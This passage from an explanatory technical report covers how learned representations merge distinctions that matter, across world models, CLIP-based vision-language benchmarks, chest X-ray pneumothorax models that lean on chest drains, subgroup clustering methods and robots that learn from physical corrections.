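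*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) criticizes bisimulation on these grounds. If a robot learns an abstraction from a reward for opening door A, the abstraction leaves out door B, so the robot can't use it when someone wants door B open. The paper's alternative keeps every variable the robot can control. It would include the vase, which the robot can break, but it might leave out a fact the robot can't change, such as whether a sheet of paper is a photograph.

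*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) instead describes a model that represents part of its state with a fixed set of symbols and predicts reward from those symbols alone. The model can adapt to a new reward without more experience if that reward uses the same symbols, so it can adapt this way to a reward that depends on the vase only if someone has included a symbol for the vase.

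### Reconstructing images or predicting codes

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct its observations as well as to predict rewards. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that reconstruction makes all information about the observations pass through the hidden state. A visible vase would then affect the training loss even if no reward depended on it. In one of Vakalis's experiments, where all four quantities were plainly visible in every frame, reconstruction alone was enough to preserve them, and using a single reward did not hurt preservation.

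Reconstruction still favors whatever contributes most to the error. A small object affects few pixels, and a rare event affects few frames. In Vakalis's experiments with models that predict their next observation in coded form, a hidden coefficient governed how one part of the observations changed over time. Tracking it would have lowered the prediction loss by only about 0.3 percent, and none of the models trained on prediction alone retained it in a form that the probes could read. When Vakalis added an output that had to predict the coefficient, the same kind of model learned it, although one of the two runs needed ten times the usual weight on that output. A model could similarly fail to represent a vase breaking if that happens only once in a thousand trips.

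Many recent systems don't use reconstruction. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, encodes the present and the future and learns to predict the future's code from the present's. According to *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), the model then doesn't use capacity on texture and lighting, and it discards what it can't predict in the space of codes. It can trivially meet this objective by giving every image the same code, a solution that resembles the one-value causal model Zennaro and colleagues described. *LeWorldModel* (2026) prevents this by pushing the codes toward a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in all directions.

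Spreading the codes out does not ensure that the distances between them reflect what matters for the task. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) trained LeWorldModel on a task in which the agent has to steer a red ball to a target without touching a white ball that moves on its own. The distance between two codes had a correlation of 0.40 with the change in the white ball's position and −0.0008 with the change in the red ball's. The codes might still contain the red ball's position in a form that distances don't show, but a planner that measures its progress by those distances can't use it.

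In other tests, predicting codes worked better than predicting observations. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compared the two in a simple movement task, using the same underlying network. As the observations became noisier and the goal took more planning steps to reach, the model that predicted observations fell further behind the one that predicted codes, especially at 25 steps. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which video models' codes became informative about actions through prediction rather than reconstruction.

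A designer can also stop the reward from shaping the representation at all. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) did this with DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, but kept image reconstruction. Scores rose in 15 games, fell in 22 and tied in 18. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) trained world models on exploration, without letting the task's reward affect them, and compared DreamerV3's reconstruction with two methods that encode observations without reconstructing them. A model whose representation isn't shaped by the task's reward is less tied to that reward, but its other predictions still determine what it keeps.

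### What it costs to keep everything

The most direct drawback of training a small model to predict everything is that it may predict the important things badly. Grimm and colleagues limited the size of their models and compared value-equivalent training with the usual method, which fits all transitions as well as possible. The value-equivalent models led to better policies in small navigation and catching tasks, especially under the tightest limits. They also did better overall in a pole-balancing task with neural networks.

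*VJEPA* (2026) expresses the cost in terms of information. Let Z be the model's state, S the part of the next observation that matters for the task, and N the rest. The information that Z carries about the observation is

I(S; Z) + I(N; Z | S).

Training on observations favors an increase in either term, which pushes the model to use capacity on N. This pressure comes from details that are intricate but predictable, such as the wallpaper pattern, because no model can predict pure noise. If the task is only to deliver parcels, the vase is also part of N. Removing the second term therefore saves capacity by dropping both the wallpaper and the vase.

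Extra detail also slows planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues consider planning at the level of pixels computationally intractable for large problems. Even when a system plans with codes, a decoder adds work during training. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) replaced only DreamerV3's reconstruction objective and reports a notable gain in computational efficiency. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) reports results for a planner that can propose actions using either learned predictions or the simulator's own states. With learned predictions, it needed about 11 milliseconds per plan and succeeded 96.3 percent of the time. With the simulator's more detailed states, it needed 781 milliseconds, about 70 times as long. Its success rate on those tasks was no better, at 95.8 percent.

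A model meant for many purposes needs broad data too. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video. After fewer than 62 more hours of robot video, it could plan movements for real robot arms without task-specific training or reward. The first stage takes far more data, but later tasks can reuse what the model learned. A designer who trains a separate value-equivalent model for each reward needs less data at the start, but has to collect new experience whenever the owner mentions something the reward left out, such as a vase.

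## Image pairs that a vision model encodes alike

Many AI systems start from a general-purpose image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. One of the most widely used is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its training moves each picture's list closer to the list for its caption and further from the lists for other captions. Captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing, so training may do as little to make CLIP record this as it does to make MuZero record a vase.

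A vision-language model combines such an encoder with a language model to answer questions about pictures. In most open systems, the language model receives only the encoder's output.

### CLIP-blind pairs

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), by Shengbang Tong and colleagues, describes a search for pictures that look different but that CLIP encodes alike. The researchers used a second encoder, DINOv2, which learned from images without any text, to identify which pictures look different. For each encoder, they measured cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two pictures' codes, which is 1 when the codes point in the same direction. They searched two large image collections for pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, which they called CLIP-blind pairs.

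The researchers then looked for a visible difference between the images in each pair and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right. Their test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores 25 percent.

Four volunteers answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly on average, so they got at least 91 percent of the pairs right. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading vision model, got 38.7 percent of the pairs right. Google's Gemini also beat chance, but every other model scored below chance.

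Merging can push a model's score below chance when it has to answer correctly for both images in a pair. Suppose a model encodes two dog images identically, but the correct answer is "left" for one and "right" for the other. If the model answers "left" with probability p each time, it gets both right with probability p(1 − p). This is at most 1/4, the score expected from random guessing, and is 0 if the model always gives the same answer. The models' explanations for their wrong answers also often included invented visual details, so a user could not tell from the explanation that anything was missing.

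Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the differences into nine kinds. They then tested how well ten CLIP-type encoders matched pictures to short descriptions, using 15 image pairs of each kind.

| Kind of difference | Example | Original CLIP, % of pairs | Best of ten encoders, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Which way a duck faces | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Presence of a feature | Whether an element is in the picture | 13.3 | 26.7 |
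| State | Whether the ground is wet | 20.0 | 73.3 |
| Count | How many objects there are | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Position | Where one object is relative to another | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Color | What color an object is | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Structure | An object's physical features | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Text | What a sign says | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| Viewpoint | Where the camera was | 13.3 | 53.3 |

The largest encoder had about 5 billion parameters, nearly twelve times as many as the original, but averaged only 33.3 percent. Tong and colleagues conclude that larger networks and more data helped only with state and color. The scores are rough because each pair is worth 6.7 points. The original CLIP was also at a disadvantage because the researchers chose pairs that it confused.

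Vision-language models built on CLIP tended to fail at the same kinds of question as CLIP. Across the nine kinds, the correlation with CLIP's scores was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP's encoder, and 0.31 for GPT-4V. This suggests that LLaVA-1.5 inherits CLIP's weaknesses, although some kinds of question could be harder for any model.

### Identical codes and nearly identical codes

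If a vision encoder's full output is identical for two pictures, a language model that receives only that output and a question will give each possible answer the same probability for both pictures, however capable it is. Training a better language model can then only teach it how often each answer is correct among pictures with that output, for instance that 60 percent of the dogs in them face left.

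CLIP-blind pairs have similar but not identical codes. For example, two codes of length 1 might differ in only one number, which is 0.158 for a dog facing left and −0.158 for a dog facing right. Their cosine similarity is 1 − 2 × 0.158², or about 0.95, but anyone who knows which number to check can tell which way the dog faces. That becomes hard only if the number also varies for other reasons, such as the lighting.

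Li, Koh and Du (2024) show in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* that CLIP's encoder often keeps details that CLIP doesn't use when it matches images to captions. They used pairs of photographs that differ only in where one object is, such as a mug to the left or right of a plate. On one set of left-right pairs, CLIP matched both photographs to the correct captions in 1.9 percent of pairs. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same encoder with the same weights, did so in 93.2 percent.

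The difference comes partly from which encoder outputs each system uses. CLIP's encoder produces one summary code for the whole picture and 576 codes for small patches of it. CLIP's matching uses only the summary code, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch codes. When Li and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary code alone, it scored 8.7 percent on that set, while a similarly trained version that used the patch codes scored 68.9 percent. Tong and colleagues compared only summary codes when they searched for CLIP-blind pairs, so the two images in a pair may still have clearly different patch codes.

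Li and colleagues also converted MMVP into a matching task. CLIP matched 14 percent of the pairs correctly, LLaVA-1.5 matched 36 percent, and the best model with the same encoder matched 50 percent. Better use of the encoder's output therefore recovered many of the distinctions that CLIP missed, but the best model still failed on half of the pairs.

Sometimes the information reaches the language model but has too little effect on the answer. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on simple drawings, asking about two circles or how many times two lines cross. Vision-language models often answered such questions wrongly, but a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers, could solve both tasks with at least 99.47 percent accuracy in two small models. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar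 result in three models, where the evidence for the right answer could be read from the middle layers but had little influence on the output until the last layers.

Vision-language models also seem to depend on having words for what they see. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that they are much better at matching items across pictures when the items are familiar and have names, even when their encodings hold enough detail to match unfamiliar ones. Training on the matching task reduced this dependence. In such cases a designer only needs to train the model to use the detail it already encodes, without adding a new sensor or encoder.

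### Adding a second encoder

Tong and colleagues tried to restore the missing distinctions by giving LLaVA (the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5) image encodings from both CLIP and DINOv2. Each encoder separates some images that the other encodes alike, so a model that receives both encodings can make distinctions that it would lose with either one alone.

They first blended the CLIP and DINOv2 codes in a weighted sum. As DINOv2's share rose from 0 to 75 percent, LLaVA's score on MMVP rose from 5.5 to 18.7 percent, but its score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. With DINOv2 alone, the scores fell to 13.4 percent and 68.5. CLIP learned from captions, which probably makes its codes easier for a language model to connect with words.

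Keeping the two sets of codes separate and alternating between them worked better. LLaVA's MMVP score rose to 16.7 percent and its instruction score rose slightly, to 82.8. The same change raised the stronger LLaVA-1.5's MMVP score from 24.7 to 31.3 percent at the same image resolution. But the language model had to process 1,152 codes per picture instead of 576, and scores fell by 2.6 points on reading text in images, 2.3 on a broad test of visual abilities and 2.9 on the instruction test. Scores on two other tests rose.

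A second encoder cannot restore a difference that both encoders merge. This search could not have found such a difference, because it relied on DINOv2 to show that two pictures differed. The remaining failures may also have little to do with the encoders. Li and colleagues report that changing how LLaVA-1.5 generates its answers to make them depend more on the picture helped about as much as adding the second encoder.

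### Model metamers

Researchers can also construct merged pictures without using a second encoder. In color science, metamers are lights with different physical compositions that look the same to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made the equivalent for neural networks. They recorded a network's activity at one stage as it processed a photograph. Then, without changing the network, they repeatedly adjusted an image of random noise until the image produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Every later stage then also responded as it did to the photograph, and the network put both images in the same category.

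People sorted the resulting images into 16 categories. They recognized images matched at early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. For images matched at the latest stages, their accuracy was close to chance, and many of them looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, five of which were trained on especially large datasets. It also happened with networks trained without category labels, and with two speech-recognition networks whose metamers sounded like noise to people.

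Feather and colleagues found that metamers were easier to recognize when the network had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on images with small changes designed to fool it. Late-stage metamers were still harder to recognize than natural images for every network they tested.

Other networks usually failed to recognize a standard network's late-stage metamers too, which suggests that much of the merging is specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this with its finding that images matched to a single network's late layers were unrecognizable, while images matched to several networks at once could look natural. Combining encoders should therefore remove many of the merges that only one of them makes.

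A robot is unlikely to encounter a metamer by chance, because cameras rarely capture structured noise. The risk is greater for an AI that searches for inputs that produce a desired encoding, since noise can produce it as well as a real object can. Metamers also test only whether a network treats different things as alike. As Feather and colleagues point out, a network that just copied its input would pass without recognizing anything.

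### Are representations converging?

If each network merges different image pairs, these merges might disappear as models improve and become more alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that AI models' representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They found that as vision models and language models grow, they increasingly agree on which items are similar.

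Gröger and colleagues question this evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Larger models can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons, so the researchers compared each score with scores computed after randomly shuffling which items corresponded. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend toward greater overall similarity then largely disappeared. Larger models still agreed more about which items are nearest neighbors, but not about the distances between them.

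Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can remove the trend, because researchers apply it to the best score over many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models converge to.

Some of the similarity may come from the models' design rather than from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models were more alike (a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The trained models agreed most strongly on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

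AI models can agree completely with each other and still merge distinctions that people make. If two encoders both place a left-facing dog next to its mirror image, their nearest neighbors match, but both have merged the same two images. The theorem on natural latents guarantees some shared variables only for agents that make the same predictions, and these similarity scores don't test whether the models do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among world models as largely unexplored.

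### What the 2026 models can tell apart

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now mostly out of date. *AMVICC* (2026) tested eleven newer models on MMVP. The best, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, was still clearly weak in only one of the nine kinds of difference, counting. On the simple drawings from *Vision language models are blind*, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 87 percent in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

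*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is a later, harder test with 388 questions that need little language or knowledge, such as following a line through a tangle. In January 2026 the best model answered 49.7 percent correctly, compared with 94.1 percent for adults.

The largest of the newer tests is *HumanSightBench*, from November (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Su, Lin and colleagues wrote 2,876 questions and kept only those that three people had independently answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6 percent, up from 37.2 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose from 50 to 79.7 percent on mirror images and from 28 to 84 percent on tracing lines. Counting improved only from 10.7 to 27.5 percent, though this was still the best counting result of any model.

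Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, so these figures are not everyday error rates. But they also counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right. One question asks which way a cartoon fox is looking and offers five options, so three random guesses would include the right answer about 49 percent of the time. The fox's head faces forward, but its eyes look left. GPT-6 Astra and three other leading models answered "toward the observer" on every attempt. This looks like the merging of left-facing and right-facing dogs, though Su and colleagues caution that a wrong answer does not show where in the model the error arose.

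*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted the failures of 24 models by their main cause. On still images, 66 percent of failures were errors of perception, and misread orientation was among the most common. Models did much worse on *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting the separate regions in a drawing. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people averaged 96.1 percent.

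In other cases, the newer models make distinctions that people miss. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did better than adults in their twenties and thirties at telling real portraits from generated ones. No model had done so a month earlier. More capable models have thus recovered many lost distinctions and added new ones, but none yet makes every visual distinction that people make. The same study found that the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so referring only low-confidence answers to a person would miss many mistakes.

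## Chest X-ray models that merge treated and untreated collapsed lungs

An encoder can fail to record a visible difference, but the people who label the training data can also merge two groups before training starts. The label "pneumothorax", for example, covers both untreated patients and patients who already have a chest drain. A pneumothorax is a lung collapse caused by air leaking between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray.

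Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues point out in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020) that an untreated pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is life-threatening, while a treated one poses almost no risk to the patient. A program that alerts doctors to collapsed lungs is therefore useful mainly for untreated patients. They call it "hidden stratification" when a dataset contains unrecognized groups that may affect a model's training, its measured performance and patient outcomes.

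### How a radiologist found the untreated group

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a standard image network that another researcher had trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The collection has labels for 14 conditions but none for chest drains. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes, which the paper calls error auditing, and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces (collapsed lungs) it missed were in images without a drain. Oakden-Rayner, who is a radiologist, then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set and labeled whether each showed a drain. The paper reports that 80 percent did.

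| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of cases found | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% | 60% |

The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumothorax a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The third column uses a threshold so lenient that the model falsely flags half of the people without pneumothorax. At that threshold, it still misses 15 percent of the untreated cases.

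A drain is much easier to see than a small pneumothorax, which radiologists often miss. Because drains and the pneumothorax label usually occur together, a network can reduce its training error by learning to detect drains.

Models can also do worse on a group because it is rare in the training data. In a test on everyday photographs, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training images for "marine mammals". Accuracy fell by 14 points on dolphins but by only 4 on the whole class. Models don't always do worst on rare groups, though. In a set of bone and joint X-rays labeled only "normal" or "abnormal", the model had an AUC of 0.98 for implanted metal, which made up 11 percent of the abnormal cases, but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which made up 43 percent. Metal is easy to see, while joint disease is subtle and was often missed in the original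 labels.

### What the average hides

The share of all pneumothoraces that the model finds is the average of the shares for the two groups, weighted by their split. With the paper's figures, this is

0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.962.

Among 1,000 patients with pneumothorax, the model would miss 8 of the 800 treated patients and 30 of the 200 untreated ones. It would miss less than 4 percent overall, but most of those would be untreated patients who need help.

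The result, 96 percent, is higher than the 94 percent the paper reports. The same weights give an AUC of 0.906 instead of 0.87, assuming that both groups' AUCs use the same images without pneumothorax. A smaller share of drains would explain both differences. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in the test set supplied with CXR-14, or 63 percent, show a drain. With that split, the averages are 94 percent and 0.88, close to the published totals. The model would then miss about 6 treated and 55 untreated patients in every 1,000.

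An average can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. With an 80/20 split between treated and untreated patients, raising the AUC for treated patients by 0.05 adds 0.04 to the overall figure. The AUC for untreated patients would have to rise by 0.20 to add as much. A developer who compares versions by overall score may therefore pick the one that is best at finding drains.

The overall score also depends on where the test images come from. In an emergency department where no patient has a drain yet, the same model's AUC would be about 0.77.

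### Do newer models still rely on the drain?

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained to match X-rays with text, as CLIP does with photographs and captions. Five were better at detecting collapsed lungs (pneumothoraces) with drains than those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a score that accounts for how rare the condition is. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on another dataset, so it is not evidence of progress.

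Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap in MedCLIP, one of the same six models. A simple classifier they trained on its image codes had an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The size of the gap is uncertain because they used another network to detect drains in images without pneumothorax, and when they checked five of these images, three contained drains that the network had not detected.

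The problem may be avoidable. Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial chest X-ray model in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021). The model's AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did not perform meaningfully worse in any of the subgroups they examined.

### Merged labels and merged representations

A network trained on merged labels may still represent the groups differently. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of a photograph dataset into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels. The network's representations of images with the same label became very similar, but a clustering program could still recover the original ten classes from the small differences that remained.

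The chest X-ray network also partly separated treated from untreated patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered its codes for pneumothorax images. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in a cluster with many errors and 84 percent of those in a cluster with few.

A model that represents the drain may still not represent the signs of a collapsed lung that a doctor would look for when there is no drain. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, tested whether a network that relied on drains also represented those signs. In their training data, three quarters of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, as did one quarter of the others. They tested the network only on collapsed lungs without drains and healthy lungs with them. Its AUC was 0.23, so given one of each, it usually ranked the healthy lung as more likely to be collapsed.

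Kina and Petersen left the network unchanged and adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without drains. The adjustment removes the effect of how common pneumothorax was in each group during training. Suppose pneumothorax affected 75 percent of the training patients with drains and 25 percent of those without. The adjustment would divide the odds for patients with drains by 3 and multiply the odds for the others by 3. A score of 0.6 for a patient with a drain would become 0.33, and a score of 0.4 for a patient without one would become 0.67.

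This kind of adjustment raised the AUC on the pattern-breaking cases from 0.23 to 0.73. The network's output therefore still contained information about the lung, hidden by the weight it gave to the drain. The AUC on cases that fit the training pattern fell from 0.995 to 0.73, because drains no longer helped. The method requires someone to record whether each new patient has a drain. The test sets had only 100 images.

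Small pneumothoraces may be a harder case. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the unchanged codes of eight pretrained encoders, including six medical models already trained on chest X-rays. Among the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, the best classifier found 96.7 percent of those with a chest tube, but no classifier did better than guessing on those without one. After further training that also changed the encoders, one model found 72 percent of the cases without a tube and another found 59 percent.

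That failure alone doesn't prove that the encoders had lost the information, because the classifiers could have learned to look only for tubes. A second test makes a loss more plausible. The models had to outline the pneumothorax, and detecting a tube helps little with that. On small pneumothoraces without a tube, the best model scored only 0.308, where 1 is a perfect match, even though its developers had trained the whole network for the task.

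The remedy depends on where the merge happened. If only the labels merged the groups, a developer can relabel some images and retrain the last layer, or adjust the scores as Kina and Petersen did. If the representation has also lost the difference, the developer needs to train the encoder further or replace it.

### Recovering hidden groups by clustering

When nobody has labeled the groups, developers can try to find them in the model's representations. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called GEORGE. It first trains a network on the coarse labels, then clusters the network's representations of the examples within each class. It chooses the number of clusters automatically and looks for small ones, since these often contain the rare cases that the network gets wrong. GEORGE then trains a second network to minimize the highest average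 error among the clusters.

Suppose 80% of patients are treated, and the average training error is 0.1 for them and 0.5 for untreated patients. Ordinary training minimizes the overall average, which is 0.18. If the clusters matched the two groups, GEORGE would instead focus on reducing the untreated group's error of 0.5.

Sohoni and colleagues did not test GEORGE on chest X-rays. One task was to tell land birds from water birds in images where 95 percent of the birds appear against their usual background. GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 63.3 to 76.2 percent, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3 to 95.7 percent. In another task, classifying hair as blond or not, GEORGE raised accuracy on blond men, the worst-performing group, from 40.3 to 53.7 percent. Training with the true group labels raised that group's accuracy to 89.3 percent.

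GEORGE did less well on blond men because its clusters were impure. One cluster contained most of the blond men, but they made up as little as 14 percent of it. Clustering the codes of a different network, trained on many more images, produced a far purer cluster and raised accuracy on blond men to 87.3 percent. On the other datasets, those codes worked less well than the original ones.

GEORGE did not improve the classification of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The true group labels didn't help either, which suggests that the worst group was harder to classify. Clustering was still useful for measurement. In most runs it separated benign lesions that had needed a biopsy, and the model's AUC on this group was 0.875, compared with 0.957 overall.

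No clustering method can separate two groups with identical codes. Sohoni and colleagues observe that the network must then be equally accurate on both, because its output depends only on the code. The merge can still cause harm. Suppose a perfect pneumothorax detector gave treated and untreated patients the same codes. It would find every case, but with an 80/20 split between treated and untreated patients, four in five alerts would be for patients who already had a drain, and doctors could not use it to decide whom to see first. GEORGE searches for groups with different error rates, so it may miss groups that matter to a doctor but have similar error rates.

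Later studies used clustering to audit models. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) sorted chest X-rays into 15 groups using CLIP's codes and the predictions of a model that detects enlarged hearts. The model was about 90 percent accurate on most groups but under 60 percent on some, which was worse than on any group found by comparing recorded attributes such as age and sex. Some of these low-scoring groups may contain only borderline cases, since the sorting used the model's own predictions. The groups also didn't match the recorded attributes, so a person would have to work out what the images in each one had in common.

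In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to do well on every cluster and found that this usually helped the worst-off patient groups too. Their best method raised the worst group's average AUC across skin and breast images from 0.851 to 0.869. They also proved that if a group consists of whole clusters, its average error cannot exceed that of the worst cluster. But their clusters mixed men and women, and young and old, so the proof doesn't guarantee the improvement they observed.

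Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, instead predict named attributes, such as age or image quality, so that doctors can understand the groups. They added these predicted groups to five existing training methods. On chest X-rays, the worst group's accuracy rose by 1.9 to 13.3 points with four of the methods and fell by 3.2 points with the fifth, which had initially been the most accurate.

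### What it costs to label the groups by hand

Having experts label a known distinction is the surest way to restore it, but their time is expensive. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, 2023) describes a cheaper approach. A radiologist had already labeled drains in 1,592 images, and non-experts labeled another 3,709. The radiologist's images were used to check the non-experts' work. The non-expert labels cover only images with pneumothorax, so Pedersen and colleagues needed a network to label the rest.

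Software can now do some of this work quickly and with little hardware. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a coding agent designed a drain detector that trained in 30 minutes on one graphics card, using Cheplygina's labels. It was 97.1 percent accurate on held-out images from the same collection. The researchers then used it to label other images, including some from other hospitals, without checking the results by hand. The detector could do this only because a radiologist had already noticed that drains mattered and people had labeled thousands of examples.

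Dividing a class also leaves fewer examples in each part. The 973 untreated cases in the CXR-14 test set are enough to measure a detection rate of 85 percent to within about 2 percentage points. Dividing them further by sex, four age bands and four sizes of pneumothorax gives 32 groups of about 30 cases each, and the margin grows to about 13 points. Small groups also have few training examples. Developers can show the model the rare cases more often, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that this can make it worse at the other cases.

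Dividing a class into subtypes has no natural stopping point. Lung cancers, for example, can be solid or partly solid, and central or peripheral, and each combination could have further subtypes. Masroor and colleagues used a statistical criterion to choose the number of clusters. For one set of skin images, they got seven, and using three, five or nine generally gave worse results. The criterion measures how well the clusters fit the images, not whether doctors would treat the patients differently.

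Marschak's rule, that a distinction matters only if some action has a different payoff, gives a better point at which to stop dividing patients into groups. For an alert system, it would separate treated from untreated patients and ignore differences that never affect who needs a doctor first. But someone has to know which decisions depend on the groups, and a new treatment can change those decisions or leave new marks on the images, so the list of groups needs regular revision. Some groups that doctors would treat differently may also look the same on an X-ray. Relabeling can't help a model tell them apart from the image alone, so it would need other information, such as the patient's medical record.

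## A robot arm that is taught a missing feature

Relabeling X-rays takes an expert who already knows which groups to separate. A household robot can get help from an untrained user, who can push its arm when it does something wrong. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used such pushes first to detect that a robot's reward function lacked a feature, and later to teach the robot that feature.

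In their standard example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee to a table and passes over a laptop. Its designers gave it a short list of features, such as the efficiency of its motion and the cup's height above the table. The cost of a path x, which the robot tries to keep low, is a weighted sum:

θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + …

Each Φ is the total of one feature along the path, and the matching θ is that feature's weight. If no feature depends on the laptop, a path over it and a path around it can have the same total on every feature. The two paths then have the same cost whatever the weights are, even though the owner strongly prefers one.

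Here the reward function's features merge the two paths. The robot's world model still separates them because it includes the laptop's position, so the robot can compute the missing feature without a new sensor.

### How a push reveals a missing feature

A robot that learns from corrections usually treats each one as evidence about how to weight the features it already has. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that this shows which weights fit best, but not whether any of them fit well. They model a person as someone who usually picks low-cost actions, with the probability of an action with cost C proportional to e^(−βC). At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows they more reliably choose the lowest-cost action. Other methods typically fix β in advance,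 but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from the person's behavior and treat a low value as a sign that the robot's features can't explain that behavior.

For a push, the estimate is

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here u is the push, measured as torques on the robot's joints, and u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. A push has k dimensions, and λ is the weight the model gives to the person's effort. The estimate is high when the person changed the known features with little wasted effort.

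In a simplified example, the robot's only feature is the cup's height, and each push has a downward part and a sideways part. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down with a strength of 3 and accidentally pushes sideways with a strength of 1. The downward part alone would have lowered the cup just as much, so the difference in the formula is (9 + 1) − 9 = 1. Someone else, who wants the cup away from the laptop, pushes sideways with a strength of 4 and happens to push down with a strength of 3. The difference is then (9 + 16) − 9 = 16, so the robot's confidence is a sixteenth as high.

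The robot then changes its weights according to

θ′ = θ − αp[Φ(x′) − Φ(x)],

where x is its planned path, x′ is the path after the push, and α sets the size of the step. The factor p is the probability that the robot's features explain the push, which it estimates partly from β̂. Ordinary methods in effect set p to 1.

Without the check, the robot wrongly treats the sideways push as a correction to height. If the push reduced the path's total height by 3 and α is 0.1, the weight on height rises from 0 to 0.3. The robot will now keep the cup close to the table, which the person did not ask for, and may still carry it over the laptop. With the check and p = 0.05, the weight rises by only 0.015. In one of the paper's examples, a person tried to keep a cup upright while the robot knew only about its distance from the table. Without the check, the robot kept changing the weight on that distance,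 and its path oscillated.

The check limits the false learning and gives the robot a reason to stop and ask for clarification, but it doesn't teach the robot about the laptop.

### Testing the check on 36 people

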